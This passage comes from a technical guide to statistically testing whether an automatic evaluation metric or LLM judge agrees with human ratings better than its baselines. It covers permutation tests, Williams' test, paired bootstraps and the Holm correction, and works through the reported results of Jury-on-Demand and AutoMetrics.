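| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

They conclude that turning sampling off makes a judge less accurate. The evidence is weak, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than one standard deviation between runs. The gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points from majority voting are more convincing, at least for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose runs differed by half a point or less. A single answer without sampling is easier to reproduce, but the majority vote of three sampled answers agreed better with people.

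The number of calls needed depends on how close the decision is. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 trials matched the majority of all 50 trials 95% of the time, and the most variable questions needed 15. The comparison is with the judge's own long-run verdict, so it shows how many calls give a stable answer but not whether that answer is correct.

Since some outputs get the same score every time and others don't, an equal number of calls for each wastes money. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, work out a better allocation for a fixed number of calls B. If output i has a score variance of σ_i² and gets n_i calls, the standard error of its average score is σ_i / √n_i. To make the largest of these errors as small as possible, the number of calls should be proportional to the variance:

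n_i = B × σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

For example, take three outputs whose scores have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and a budget of 30 calls.

| Output | Standard deviation | Equal calls | Error | Calls by variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 0.16 | 6 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.0 | 10 | 0.32 | 23 | 0.21 |

The worst error falls from 0.32 to 0.21. With equal allocation, reaching 0.21 would take 23 calls for each output, or 69 in total.

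The variances are unknown at the start, so the practical version of the method first gives every output the same number of calls and uses the scores to estimate each output's variance. Each later call goes to the output with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. The method overestimates the variance of outputs with few calls, so that getting identical scores by chance doesn't end an output's sampling too early.

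Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 chatbot answers, using two small judges (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano) to rate four qualities. They collected 30 ratings per answer and simulated new calls by drawing from these. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the worst error with 50,000 calls was 0.413 under equal allocation and 0.265 under the new method. With 100,000 calls, equal allocation still had an error of 0.291.

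The paper describes the saving as about half the calls. Its results support that in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, where the new method had a lower error with 50,000 calls than equal allocation had with 100,000. In the other four its error was somewhat higher, though it always beat equal allocation at the same budget. The paper also uses a key setting that was chosen because it worked well across these same experiments, and a poor choice removed most of the advantage.

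The starting phase used about 20,000 calls, or 20 per answer, so the method as tested is of little use to someone who can make only three or five per answer. A version with fewer calls would make three for every output and use the remaining calls on outputs whose three scores differ. This can still miss some variation, because an output whose score varies may get the same score three times. The longer starting phase is meant to avoid that problem.

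The method also minimises the largest error in any one output's score, but noise in a score lowers tau only if it changes the output's place in the ranking. Extra calls are therefore most useful for outputs whose scores are close together, while a rough score is enough for an output far above or below the rest. Once the judge's noise is small, the remaining budget is better spent on human ratings for new outputs, because more judge calls do not reduce the test-data error.

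## Testing whether a metric beats its baselines

A new metric is worth adopting only if it agrees with human judgements better than existing metrics do. Testing this requires baselines, scores from every metric on the same outputs, and a statistical test of the difference between two taus.

### Choosing the baselines

Published taus make poor baselines because, as Oliva and colleagues found, developers checked their metrics in ways that can't be compared. A researcher therefore has to rerun every baseline on the new test set. A fair list has at least four entries:

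- The best existing metric for the task, chosen on separate data.
- An LLM judge that gets the raters' own instructions. If the raters worked from a page of guidelines and only the new metric's prompt includes them, the new metric may win because of the guidelines and not because of its design.
- The length of the output.
- A simple regression trained on the same ratings as the new metric, like the ridge regression in the audit of image-caption metrics.

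The baselines also need comparable tuning. A developer who tries 50 prompts for the new metric and keeps the best should do the same for the baseline judge, using the same rated examples. For metrics that need training, Zhang and colleagues recommend at least three runs with different seeds, because two runs of the same metric can differ by more than the gap between two metrics.

Choosing the strongest baseline on the test data is a mistake because the highest tau is partly due to luck. Suppose ten baselines are equally good, each tau has a standard error of 0.05, and the errors of any two correlate at 0.8. The highest tau will be about 1.54 × 0.05 × √0.2 = 0.03 too high on average, which puts the new metric at a disadvantage. The new metric's tau will be inflated in the same way if its developer tests ten versions on the test data and reports the best.

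### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Suppose the new metric has a tau of 0.45 and the baseline a tau of 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.10. Their 95% intervals, 0.25 to 0.65 and 0.10 to 0.50, overlap a lot, but this overlap isn't enough to conclude that the data can't separate the two metrics. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists drawing that conclusion from overlap among the common misreadings of confidence intervals.

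What matters is the gap of 0.15, which has a standard error of its own:

standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. It is high if a test set that happens to raise one metric's tau usually raises the other's too. With ρ = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.01 − 0.016) = 0.063, and the interval for the gap is 0.15 ± 0.12, or 0.03 to 0.27. Treating the two taus as unrelated gives a standard error of √0.02 = 0.141 and an interval of −0.13 to 0.43.

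| Correlation between the estimates | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | −0.13 to 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | −0.05 to 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| 0.95 | 0.032 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

In this example, the interval excludes zero once the correlation exceeds about 0.71. At a correlation of 0.8, an unpaired comparison would need five times as much data as a paired one to be equally precise.

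Even for independent estimates, two 95% confidence intervals can overlap when the gap between the estimates is significant. Intervals of equal width overlap until the gap reaches 3.92 times the standard error of either estimate, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. If the intervals don't overlap, the gap is significant, because its standard error can't exceed the sum of the two separate ones.

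Graham and Baldwin (2014) point out in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* that testing each tau against zero gives no reliable evidence about the difference between them. On the same data, a tau of 0.21 can be significant and one of 0.19 not, so a new metric isn't shown to be better just because only its tau is significant.

### Metrics resemble one another more than they resemble people

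Two estimates are often highly correlated because metrics tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) collected about 270,000 scores from nine datasets of dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translations. For each input, they measured the distance between two sets of scores as the share of pairs of systems that the two sets rank differently, so tau is 1 − 2 × distance.

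| What they compared | Average distance | Equivalent tau |
|---|---|---|
| Two human criteria, such as readability and content | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A human criterion and an automatic metric | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If two metrics agree with each other at 0.60 but with people at only 0.30, they must often rank the same wrong output higher. The two metrics therefore tend to do badly on the same articles. A paired comparison removes this shared error by using only the difference between the two metrics on each article.

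Colombo and colleagues also trained a model to predict human scores from all the automatic metrics together. The tau between its predictions and the human scores rarely exceeded 0.4 on unseen data, while human ratings on other criteria predicted the scores much better. A metric that slightly beats ROUGE but makes mostly the same mistakes therefore adds little, even when reported with other metrics. Colombo and colleagues suggest that developers should also aim for low similarity to existing metrics.

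The study covers word-overlap and embedding metrics, including several similar variants of ROUGE, but no LLM judges. A judge may share far fewer mistakes with BLEU than BERTScore does, in which case pairing helps less. Gao and colleagues proved that when comparing two systems' scores on the same inputs, pairing is not always more efficient, because its efficiency depends on how the scores vary together. On WMT data, pairing was generally more efficient.

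### The permutation test

A permutation test asks how large a gap would arise if it made no difference which metric produced which score. The version that Deutsch and colleagues recommended in 2021 has five steps:

1. Put both metrics on the same scale by subtracting each metric's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Calculate each metric's tau with the human scores, and the gap between the two.
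3. For every output, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two metrics' scores for that output. Leave the human scores alone.
4. Recalculate both taus and the gap from the shuffled scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

Four invented outputs are few enough to go through every possible shuffle.

| Output | Human score | New metric | Baseline |
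|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 2 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| D | 4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The new metric orders all six pairs correctly, so its tau is 1. The baseline reverses A and B, and C and D, so its tau is 0.33 and the gap is 0.67. Four coin tosses can fall in 16 ways. The gap is 0.67 in two of them (including the original arrangement), 0.33 in four, 0 in four, −0.33 in four and −0.67 in two. The p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, so even a perfect tau on four outputs is weak evidence of an advantage.

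Step 5 has to count shuffles whose gap equals the real gap, as well as those whose gap is larger. The published pseudocode counts only the larger ones, which would give a p-value of 0 here. This makes little difference with thousands of outputs, but a system-level tau on a few systems can take so few values that exact matches are common.

The coin toss can also decide whether to swap a larger block of scores. Swapping all the scores for one input at a time tests whether the result would hold for other inputs with the same systems. Swapping all the scores for one system at a time tests whether it would hold for other systems on the same inputs. Deutsch and colleagues recommend swapping the scores for one output at a time, and expect the conclusion to hold for both new systems and new inputs.

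That expectation looks too generous for a system-level tau. Suppose the new metric scores one system 0.3 standard deviations higher than the baseline does on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 1 across articles. After a separate coin toss for each of 100 articles, the average difference for that system shrinks to about 0.10 in either direction. The two shuffled metrics then have similar averages for every system, so the gaps between their taus stay close to zero. The observed gap can therefore look significant even if it comes from two or three systems that happened to suit the new metric.

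Swapping whole systems avoids the problem but needs enough systems to make a small p-value possible. Five systems allow only 32 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/32, or about 0.03.

### Williams' test

Before resampling became common, machine translation researchers compared metrics with a formula from 1959, Williams' test. It uses three Pearson correlations: r₁₃ between the new metric and the human scores, r₂₃ between the baseline and the human scores, and r₁₂ between the two metrics. With n systems or outputs:

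t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ((r₁₃ + r₂₃)²/4) × (1 − r₁₂)³) ]

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2 × r₁₂ × r₁₃ × r₂₃

The researcher compares t with Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For example, a study might have 16 systems, two metrics that correlate with the human scores at 0.95 and 0.85, and a correlation of 0.90 between the metrics. K is then 0.0185 and t is 2.56, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.01. The table varies these numbers but keeps the difference between the metrics' correlations with the human scores at 0.10.

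| Correlations with people | Correlation between the metrics | t | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.90 | 2.56 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The test detects a gap more easily when the two metrics resemble each other. Graham and Baldwin therefore warn against ranking metrics by how many others they significantly beat, because a metric that resembles many others has more chances to do so. A gap is also much easier to detect when the correlations are high, because the standard error of a Pearson correlation is roughly proportional to 1 − r², which is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.64 at 0.6.

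Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics in WMT's 2012 competition. For translation from Spanish to English, the metric with the highest correlation, TerrorCat, was not significantly better than the next four. Only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU on individual language pairs showed a significant improvement, and no metric beat BLEU on every pair.

Researchers still use the test with LLM judges. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 correlated at 0.487 with one human rater on 40 dialogues, while BLEU correlated at 0.081. The test gave t = 2.12 and p = 0.041. These values imply that the judge's scores and BLEU's correlated at only about 0.14, so pairing them added almost no statistical power, and a gap of 0.41 was barely significant.

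Williams' test assumes normally distributed scores and uses Pearson correlations. Its formula is not justified for taus or for averages of separate correlations, such as a within-input tau.

### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap extends the procedure for a single tau to the difference between two. In each redraw, the researcher uses the same rows and columns for the human scores, the new metric and the baseline, calculates both taus, and records the difference. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval for the gap. The correlation between the two taus across redraws estimates the ρ in the earlier formula.

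Unlike a permutation test, a paired bootstrap gives a range for the size of the gap, but it needs a reasonable amount of data. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) used one to compare how well language models and human experts predicted the outcomes of 30 projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Spearman correlation was 0.29 higher than one expert's, yet the p-value was 0.063. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated paired comparisons of models' accuracy on small test sets and found that every non-Bayesian method fell far short of its stated coverage. It recommends a paired Bayesian interval instead. Those simulations tested accuracy, not tau, but they are a good reason to distrust a narrow bootstrap interval from a few dozen items.

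### How often the tests find a real difference

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Nobody knows for certain which of two published metrics is better, so Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with a copy that was almost certainly worse because it scored only a random k% of each summary's words. For each value of k, they ran the tests 1,000 times on SummEval and counted how often each test found the original significantly better.

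The permutation test had the highest power at every value of k, both for system averages and within inputs. At the system level, the paired bootstrap and Williams' test almost never detected the difference. This makes sense for the bootstrap, because its intervals are very wide with 16 systems.

To explain the result for Williams' test, the researchers applied it to metrics from WMT's 2019 German–English competition, whose system-level correlations with human judgements averaged about 0.9. The test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When the researchers lowered the correlations to an average of 0.6, about the same as ROUGE-1's on SummEval, only three of those differences remained significant. Williams' test is therefore a poor choice for metrics with moderate correlations, which includes most metrics outside machine translation.

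The simulation favours the permutation test in one respect. It includes no pair of different metrics that are equally good, so it can't measure how often each test gives a false positive, and a test that is too lenient also looks powerful. Detections did fall towards zero as the damaged copy approached the original, but such copies also have nearly the same errors as the original. Because of the problem with swapping single outputs, I would trust a significant system-level result more if swapping whole systems also gave a low p-value.

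The permutation test found few real metrics that were significantly better than ROUGE. On TAC 2008 and SummEval, only BERTScore and QAEval were better at system level, and the test found no significant difference between those two. Within inputs, BERTScore was significantly better than all the others. On REALSumm, however, the ROUGE metrics did well.

### Resampling runs and test data together

If a metric's tau changes from run to run, so does its lead over a baseline. One bootstrap can cover both sources of uncertainty:

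1. Redraw the inputs and the systems, using the same draw for both metrics and the human scores.
2. If the claim concerns the average of five runs, draw five of the new metric's runs with replacement. Do the same separately for the baseline, unless the runs come in matched pairs, for example because both metrics trained on the same split. In that case, draw whole pairs.
3. Calculate the tau of each drawn run on the redrawn data, average the taus for each metric, and record the difference.
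4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

For a claim about a single run, step 2 draws one run instead of five. As with a single tau, redrawing whole runs is suitable when the runs differ in training seed or optimised prompt, but not when they differ only in judge sampling. With few runs the interval is too narrow, because redrawing understates the run variance, on average by a fifth with five runs and by a third with three.

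In the earlier example, the gap was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.063 from the test data alone. Suppose the new metric's runs have a standard deviation of 0.044 and the baseline is deterministic.

| Runs of the new metric | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.00 to 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Endless | 0.063 | 0.03 to 0.27 |

Going from one run to five lowers the standard error of the difference in tau by 14%, compared with 6% for a single tau in the previous section. The reduction is larger here because pairing removes much of the test-data error, so run-to-run variation makes up a larger share of the total.

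Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same effect when comparing the accuracy of language models across more than 100,000 pairs. In paired comparisons, randomness in the answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference in accuracy at 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Metrics may behave differently, but repeated runs are more useful for comparing two metrics than for estimating one tau.

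### Testing against several baselines

If no real differences exist, a researcher who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%, even if the tests depend on one another. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the researcher stops and counts that result and all later ones as not significant.

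| Baseline | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.004 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.010 | yes |
| ROUGE | 0.011 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | yes |
| Output length | 0.020 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | no |
| BERTScore | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | no |
| Plain LLM judge | 0.200 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.050 | no |

Without a correction, four of these invented results would count as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.010 for every test and would leave only BLEU significant.

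Holm's correction would change the results of the dialogue study with 40 items. In its table, 12 of 16 comparisons have p-values below 0.05, but none would remain significant, because the smallest p-value is 0.006 and Holm's first threshold for 16 tests is 0.003. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) applied the correction to metrics for radiology reports. The large differences between word-similarity metrics and the stronger LLM-based ones remained significant, but several of the best LLM-based metrics did not differ significantly from one another.

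A claim that a metric beats some of its baselines needs the correction for multiple comparisons, because each extra baseline gives the metric another chance to win by luck. A claim that it beats all of them doesn't need the correction, because every test has to succeed and adding baselines only makes that harder.

### Ten random splits: Jury-on-Demand

How informative a p-value is depends on the variation used to compute it. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Jury-on-Demand, a metric that combines up to nine of ten LLM judges. For each judge, a trained model uses features of the text, such as its length and topic, to predict how likely that judge is to agree with people. The system averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted agreement, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

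The baselines are better than in many papers. They include each of the ten judges alone, the average of all ten, an average of the best few (chosen on validation data), an average weighted by each judge's validation tau, and a linear regression on the judges' scores. The paper covers three qualities of summaries and three of answers based on retrieved documents. The table shows the average tau over ten runs, and the p-value is for the comparison with the best fixed jury.

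| Task | Jury-on-Demand | Best fixed jury | p-value | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, completeness | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.161 | 0.46 |
| Summaries, groundedness | 0.54 | 0.56 (three tied) | 0.981 to 0.997 | 0.56 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.116 | 0.61 |
| Retrieval, completeness | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Retrieval, groundedness | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
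| Retrieval, relevance | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.003 | 0.58 |

Li and colleagues write that their method, Jury-on-Demand, has the highest mean correlation in all six tasks, but in their table it is behind on the groundedness of summaries. The p-values there are close to 1 because the tests are one-sided and can only detect a lead by Jury-on-Demand. Testing in the other direction would give a p-value of about 0.005 in the strongest case, so a fixed jury would be significantly better by the same standard.

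The ten runs differed in the random split of the pooled examples into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. What the system learned from the split changed too, but the pool stayed the same. On average, two test sets share a fifth of their examples, and two training sets share three fifths. About 89% of the pool appears in at least one of the ten test sets (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The researchers compared the ten taus of two methods with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs and ranks of the ten differences. The test assumes independent runs, but these runs overlap. With ten runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. Many comparisons in the paper reach it, which means only that Jury-on-Demand was ahead in all ten splits. Twenty splits with the same outcome would give a p-value of about one in a million, even with no new human ratings.

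These p-values are therefore evidence that the method tends to win when someone re-splits this pool, but they don't measure how likely it is to win on new articles or questions. The same limit applies to other kinds of repetition. A low p-value shows that the training procedure wins on these test outputs regardless of the seed if only the training seed differs, or that the finished judge reliably wins on them if only its sampling differs. To cover new inputs, the researchers could set aside some source articles and questions, compare all the methods on them, and redraw those inputs in a paired bootstrap.

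Keeping each article's outputs together also matters when splitting the data into training and test sets. The pool includes SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each article. If a random split ignores the articles, almost every article in the test set also has summaries in the training set, and the models that predict reliability can learn from them.

The largest lead, 0.12 on the completeness of retrieval-based answers, has a different problem because its reference scores are not human ratings. Li and colleagues took existing reference answers, deleted some sentences, and gave the shorter versions lower scores. Length alone probably predicts part of these scores. The models that choose the judges have access to the text's length, while the fixed juries can't use it directly, so a word-count baseline would have been especially useful.

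### A detectable gap and a useful one

With enough data, even a tiny gap becomes significant. Li and colleagues therefore also report Cliff's delta, an effect size that is 1 if every run of one method beats every run of the other. On the groundedness of retrieval-based answers, the delta between Jury-on-Demand and the regression is 0.82, which is large by conventional thresholds. The gap in tau is 0.03, which means that one or two more pairs out of every hundred are in the right order. The delta is high because the taus vary little between splits, and it doesn't measure whether anyone would notice the improvement.

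Teams that combine metric scores with some human ratings can judge the gap between a new metric and its baseline by the share of ratings each one saves. Gao and colleagues measure this share as the squared correlation between score differences, so a baseline with a correlation of 0.60 saves about 36% of the ratings and a new metric with 0.65 saves about 42%. A team that would otherwise need 1,000 ratings needs 640 with the baseline and about 580 with the new metric. The new metric is then worth using if its extra cost, including the cost of scoring many unrated outputs, is less than the cost of about 60 ratings.

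It helps to decide on the smallest useful gap before seeing the results. With a threshold of 0.05 in tau, the interval for the gap leads to different conclusions:

| 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.06 to 0.14 | The new metric is better by a useful amount |
| 0.03 to 0.27 | It is better, but perhaps not by a useful amount |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | It is better by too little to matter |
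| −0.02 to 0.03 | Any improvement is too small to matter |
| −0.13 to 0.43 | The data can't settle the question |

The threshold also determines how much data to collect. If two metrics have taus near 0.4 on independent outputs and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error from the Fisher-type formula implies that a study needs about 390 rated outputs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05, and about 2,400 for a gap of 0.02. Without pairing, detecting the 0.05 gap would take about 1,900.

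## Worked example: the AutoMetrics correlations over five runs

AutoMetrics is a program that builds a metric from a small set of human ratings. Ryan and colleagues tested it on five datasets and reported every tau with a 95% interval over five runs, which makes their results a good example for applying the methods in the previous sections. The paper came out in December 2025, and the version in the proceedings of the machine learning conference ICLR has the same results table.

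### How AutoMetrics builds a metric

The user supplies a short description of the task and some outputs with human ratings, often fewer than 100. AutoMetrics then works in four steps:

1. Generate. A language model compares highly rated outputs with poorly rated ones and proposes qualities that seem to separate them. The program turns these into LLM judges. By default it makes ten with a single criterion, five with a description of every score from 1 to 5, one with rated examples in its prompt, and one whose prompt comes from an automatic search.
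2. Retrieve. The program adds MetricBank, a collection of 48 existing metrics that includes BLEU and BERTScore. Each metric has a card that describes its purpose and limits. A search model shortlists the cards that fit the task, and a language model picks 30 candidates.
3. Regress. The program scores the training outputs with the candidates, keeps the five that best predict the human ratings, and gives each a weight.
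4. Report. The user gets the weights, the correlations and the judges' written reasoning.

With fewer than 80 training examples, the default is to skip MetricBank and use only the generated judges.

The regression in step 3 is partial least squares with one component. Let X hold the candidates' scores, rescaled so that each metric has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let y hold the human ratings. The method looks for the weights w, with squares that add up to 1, that maximise cov(Xw, y)². The solution is:

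w_j = r_j / √(Σ_k r_k²)

Here r_j is metric j's Pearson correlation with the ratings on the training data. Three metrics with correlations of 0.40, 0.30 and −0.10 would get weights of 0.78, 0.59 and −0.20. AutoMetrics keeps the five metrics with the largest weights in absolute value and recalculates the weights. It then drops any generated judge with a negative weight, because those judges are supposed to agree with people.

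These weights don't account for overlap between metrics. In the researchers' travel-planning example, the final five include both "Local Cultural Integration" and "Local Experiences". Some metrics may also be selected by chance, because the five are chosen from 30 candidates on a small training set. If all 30 were unrelated to the ratings and to one another, the best of them would still have a correlation of nearly 0.4 on 37 examples. Ryan and colleagues warn about this and put a notice in the report when the final correlation isn't significant.

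### Datasets and baselines

| Dataset | Outputs | Examples | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | simplified sentences | 360 | 1 to 100 |
| HelpSteer2 | chatbot answers | 20,324 | five levels of helpfulness |
| EvalGen | product descriptions | 100 | thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| RealHumanEval | code suggestions | 5,204 | accepted or rejected |
| CoGym | travel plans | 72 | 1 to 5 |

MetricBank contains metrics designed for SimpEval and HelpSteer2, but none for the other three.

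There are five baselines. "Best existing metric" is the metric from MetricBank with the highest tau on validation data. MetaMetrics fits a regression to a fixed set of existing metrics. The fine-tuned model is ModernBERT, a small language model trained to predict the ratings. The LLM judge is given the same instructions as the human raters. DnA Eval has a language model choose three qualities and their weights before scoring.

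This list follows much of the advice in the previous section, but for some datasets the judge's instructions are short. On EvalGen, the judge gets only a question about whether the response is good (1) or bad (0), while on SimpEval it gets a full scoring guide with examples. With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics led the judge by 0.11 on EvalGen and 0.12 on RealHumanEval, which also has a one-line prompt, but by only 0.02 on SimpEval and 0.01 on HelpSteer2. Some of the larger leads may therefore come from what AutoMetrics learned about the task from rated examples, which the judge did not have.

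The plain judge also makes only one call per output, while AutoMetrics combines up to five metrics. In 25 runs with Qwen3-32B, 103 of the 125 metrics AutoMetrics selected were generated, and nearly all of those were LLM judges. Averaging five calls to the plain judge would have been a fairer comparison. There is also no baseline for output length.

### The published taus

The researchers ran the judge-based methods with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the open model Qwen3-32B. The figures are Kendall's tau with 95% intervals over five runs. The first table covers the three baselines that use neither model.

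| Dataset | Best existing metric | MetaMetrics | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.246 ± 0.00 | 0.127 ± 0.01 | 0.076 ± 0.08 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.327 ± 0.00 | 0.204 ± 0.00 | 0.039 ± 0.03 |
| EvalGen | 0.193 ± 0.00 | −0.214 ± 0.01 | 0.054 ± 0.05 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.049 ± 0.06 |
| CoGym | 0.074 ± 0.00 | −0.119 ± 0.02 | 0.223 ± 0.20 |

The judge-based methods have one result for each model.

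| Dataset | LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini | DnA Eval, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge, Qwen3-32B | DnA Eval, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.272 ± 0.02 | 0.234 ± 0.03 | 0.321 ± 0.04 | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.042 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.259 ± 0.01 | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.324 ± 0.01 | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.260 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 |
| EvalGen | 0.161 ± 0.14 | 0.174 ± 0.16 | 0.334 ± 0.06 | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.232 ± 0.19 | 0.382 ± 0.05 |
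| RealHumanEval | 0.069 ± 0.01 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.160 ± 0.00 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.071 ± 0.15 | 0.145 ± 0.00 |
| CoGym | 0.199 ± 0.13 | 0.185 ± 0.10 | −0.034 ± 0.17 | 0.276 ± 0.19 | 0.353 ± 0.25 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest average tau on all five datasets. With GPT-4o-mini, it leads on three, is 0.003 behind the best existing metric on HelpSteer2, and does badly on CoGym. The CoGym result contradicts Ryan and colleagues' claim that AutoMetrics is "consistently the best option regardless of dataset or underlying model". They are more careful in their table caption, where they count AutoMetrics as within 95% confidence of the best method on four of the five datasets with GPT-4o-mini.

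### Three rules for comparing the intervals

The paper also claims that, on every dataset except HelpSteer2 and CoGym, AutoMetrics "exceeds all baselines by greater than the 95% confidence interval". This could mean that the gap is larger than the half-width of AutoMetrics' own interval, the two intervals don't overlap, or an interval for the gap excludes zero. The table applies each rule to Qwen3-32B and the highest baseline.

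| Dataset | Highest baseline | Gap | Larger than AutoMetrics' half-width | Intervals don't overlap | 95% interval for the gap, runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | LLM judge | 0.022 | yes | no | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | LLM judge | 0.008 | no | no | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| EvalGen | LLM judge | 0.110 | yes | no | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| RealHumanEval | best existing metric | 0.007 | yes | yes | 0.002 to 0.012 |
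| CoGym | DnA Eval | 0.012 | no | no | −0.23 to 0.26 |

Only the half-width rule reproduces the claimed pattern, so the paper almost certainly used it. The rule ignores noise in the baseline. On EvalGen, the gap of 0.110 is about twice AutoMetrics' half-width of 0.05 but smaller than the judge's half-width of 0.13. On SimpEval, the gap of 0.022 barely exceeds the half-width of 0.02, so rounding could reverse the result.

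The intervals in the last column come from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with different amounts of noise. For EvalGen, dividing each half-width by 2.776 (the Student's t multiplier for five runs) recovers the standard errors:

AutoMetrics: 0.05 / 2.776 = 0.018

LLM judge: 0.13 / 2.776 = 0.047

standard error of the gap = √(0.018² + 0.047²) = 0.050

t = 0.110 / 0.050 = 2.2

Nearly all the noise comes from the judge's five runs, so the test has few degrees of freedom. For standard errors a and b from five runs each, the degrees of freedom are (a² + b²)² / (a⁴/4 + b⁴/4), which is 5.2 here. With 5.2 degrees of freedom, t must reach about 2.55 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.08, and the 95% interval for the gap is 0.110 ± 0.128.

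The main text doesn't explain how the half-widths were calculated. If they use the normal multiplier of 1.96, the standard errors would be larger, t would fall to 1.5 and the p-value would rise to about 0.18. A one-sided test with the smaller standard errors would give a p-value of about 0.04. Whether EvalGen counts as a significant win across runs therefore depends on choices that should be made before seeing the results.

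The overlap rule fails on CoGym with GPT-4o-mini. The judge's interval (0.07 to 0.33) overlaps AutoMetrics' (−0.20 to 0.14), but Welch's interval for the judge's lead (0.05 to 0.41) excludes zero. Considering only run-to-run variation, AutoMetrics is significantly worse than a plain judge in this case.

### What the five runs held fixed

The best existing metric has a half-width of 0.00 on every dataset, including EvalGen and CoGym with their few dozen test outputs. If each run had drawn a new test set, its tau on those two datasets would have moved by around 0.1 from run to run, so the same metric must have scored the same outputs all five times. The runs differed in their random seed, which can change the generated criteria, the tuned prompts and the judges' answers.

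MetaMetrics has a tau of −0.214 ± 0.01 on EvalGen, so it ranks product descriptions worse than chance consistently across the five runs. This narrow interval is misleading because the test set has only 43 outputs. The Fisher-type formula gives an interval of −0.40 to −0.01 for that sample size, so a metric with almost no relation to the labels could have produced the same result.

The paper itself has better evidence, because the researchers also scored AutoMetrics on a development set, a separate part of each dataset that they used to choose its settings. The table compares the two sets of scores with Qwen3-32B. The development scores are for the full MetricBank, 30 candidates and five final metrics.

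| Dataset | Development data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.275 ± 0.02 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.387 ± 0.00 | 0.342 ± 0.01 |
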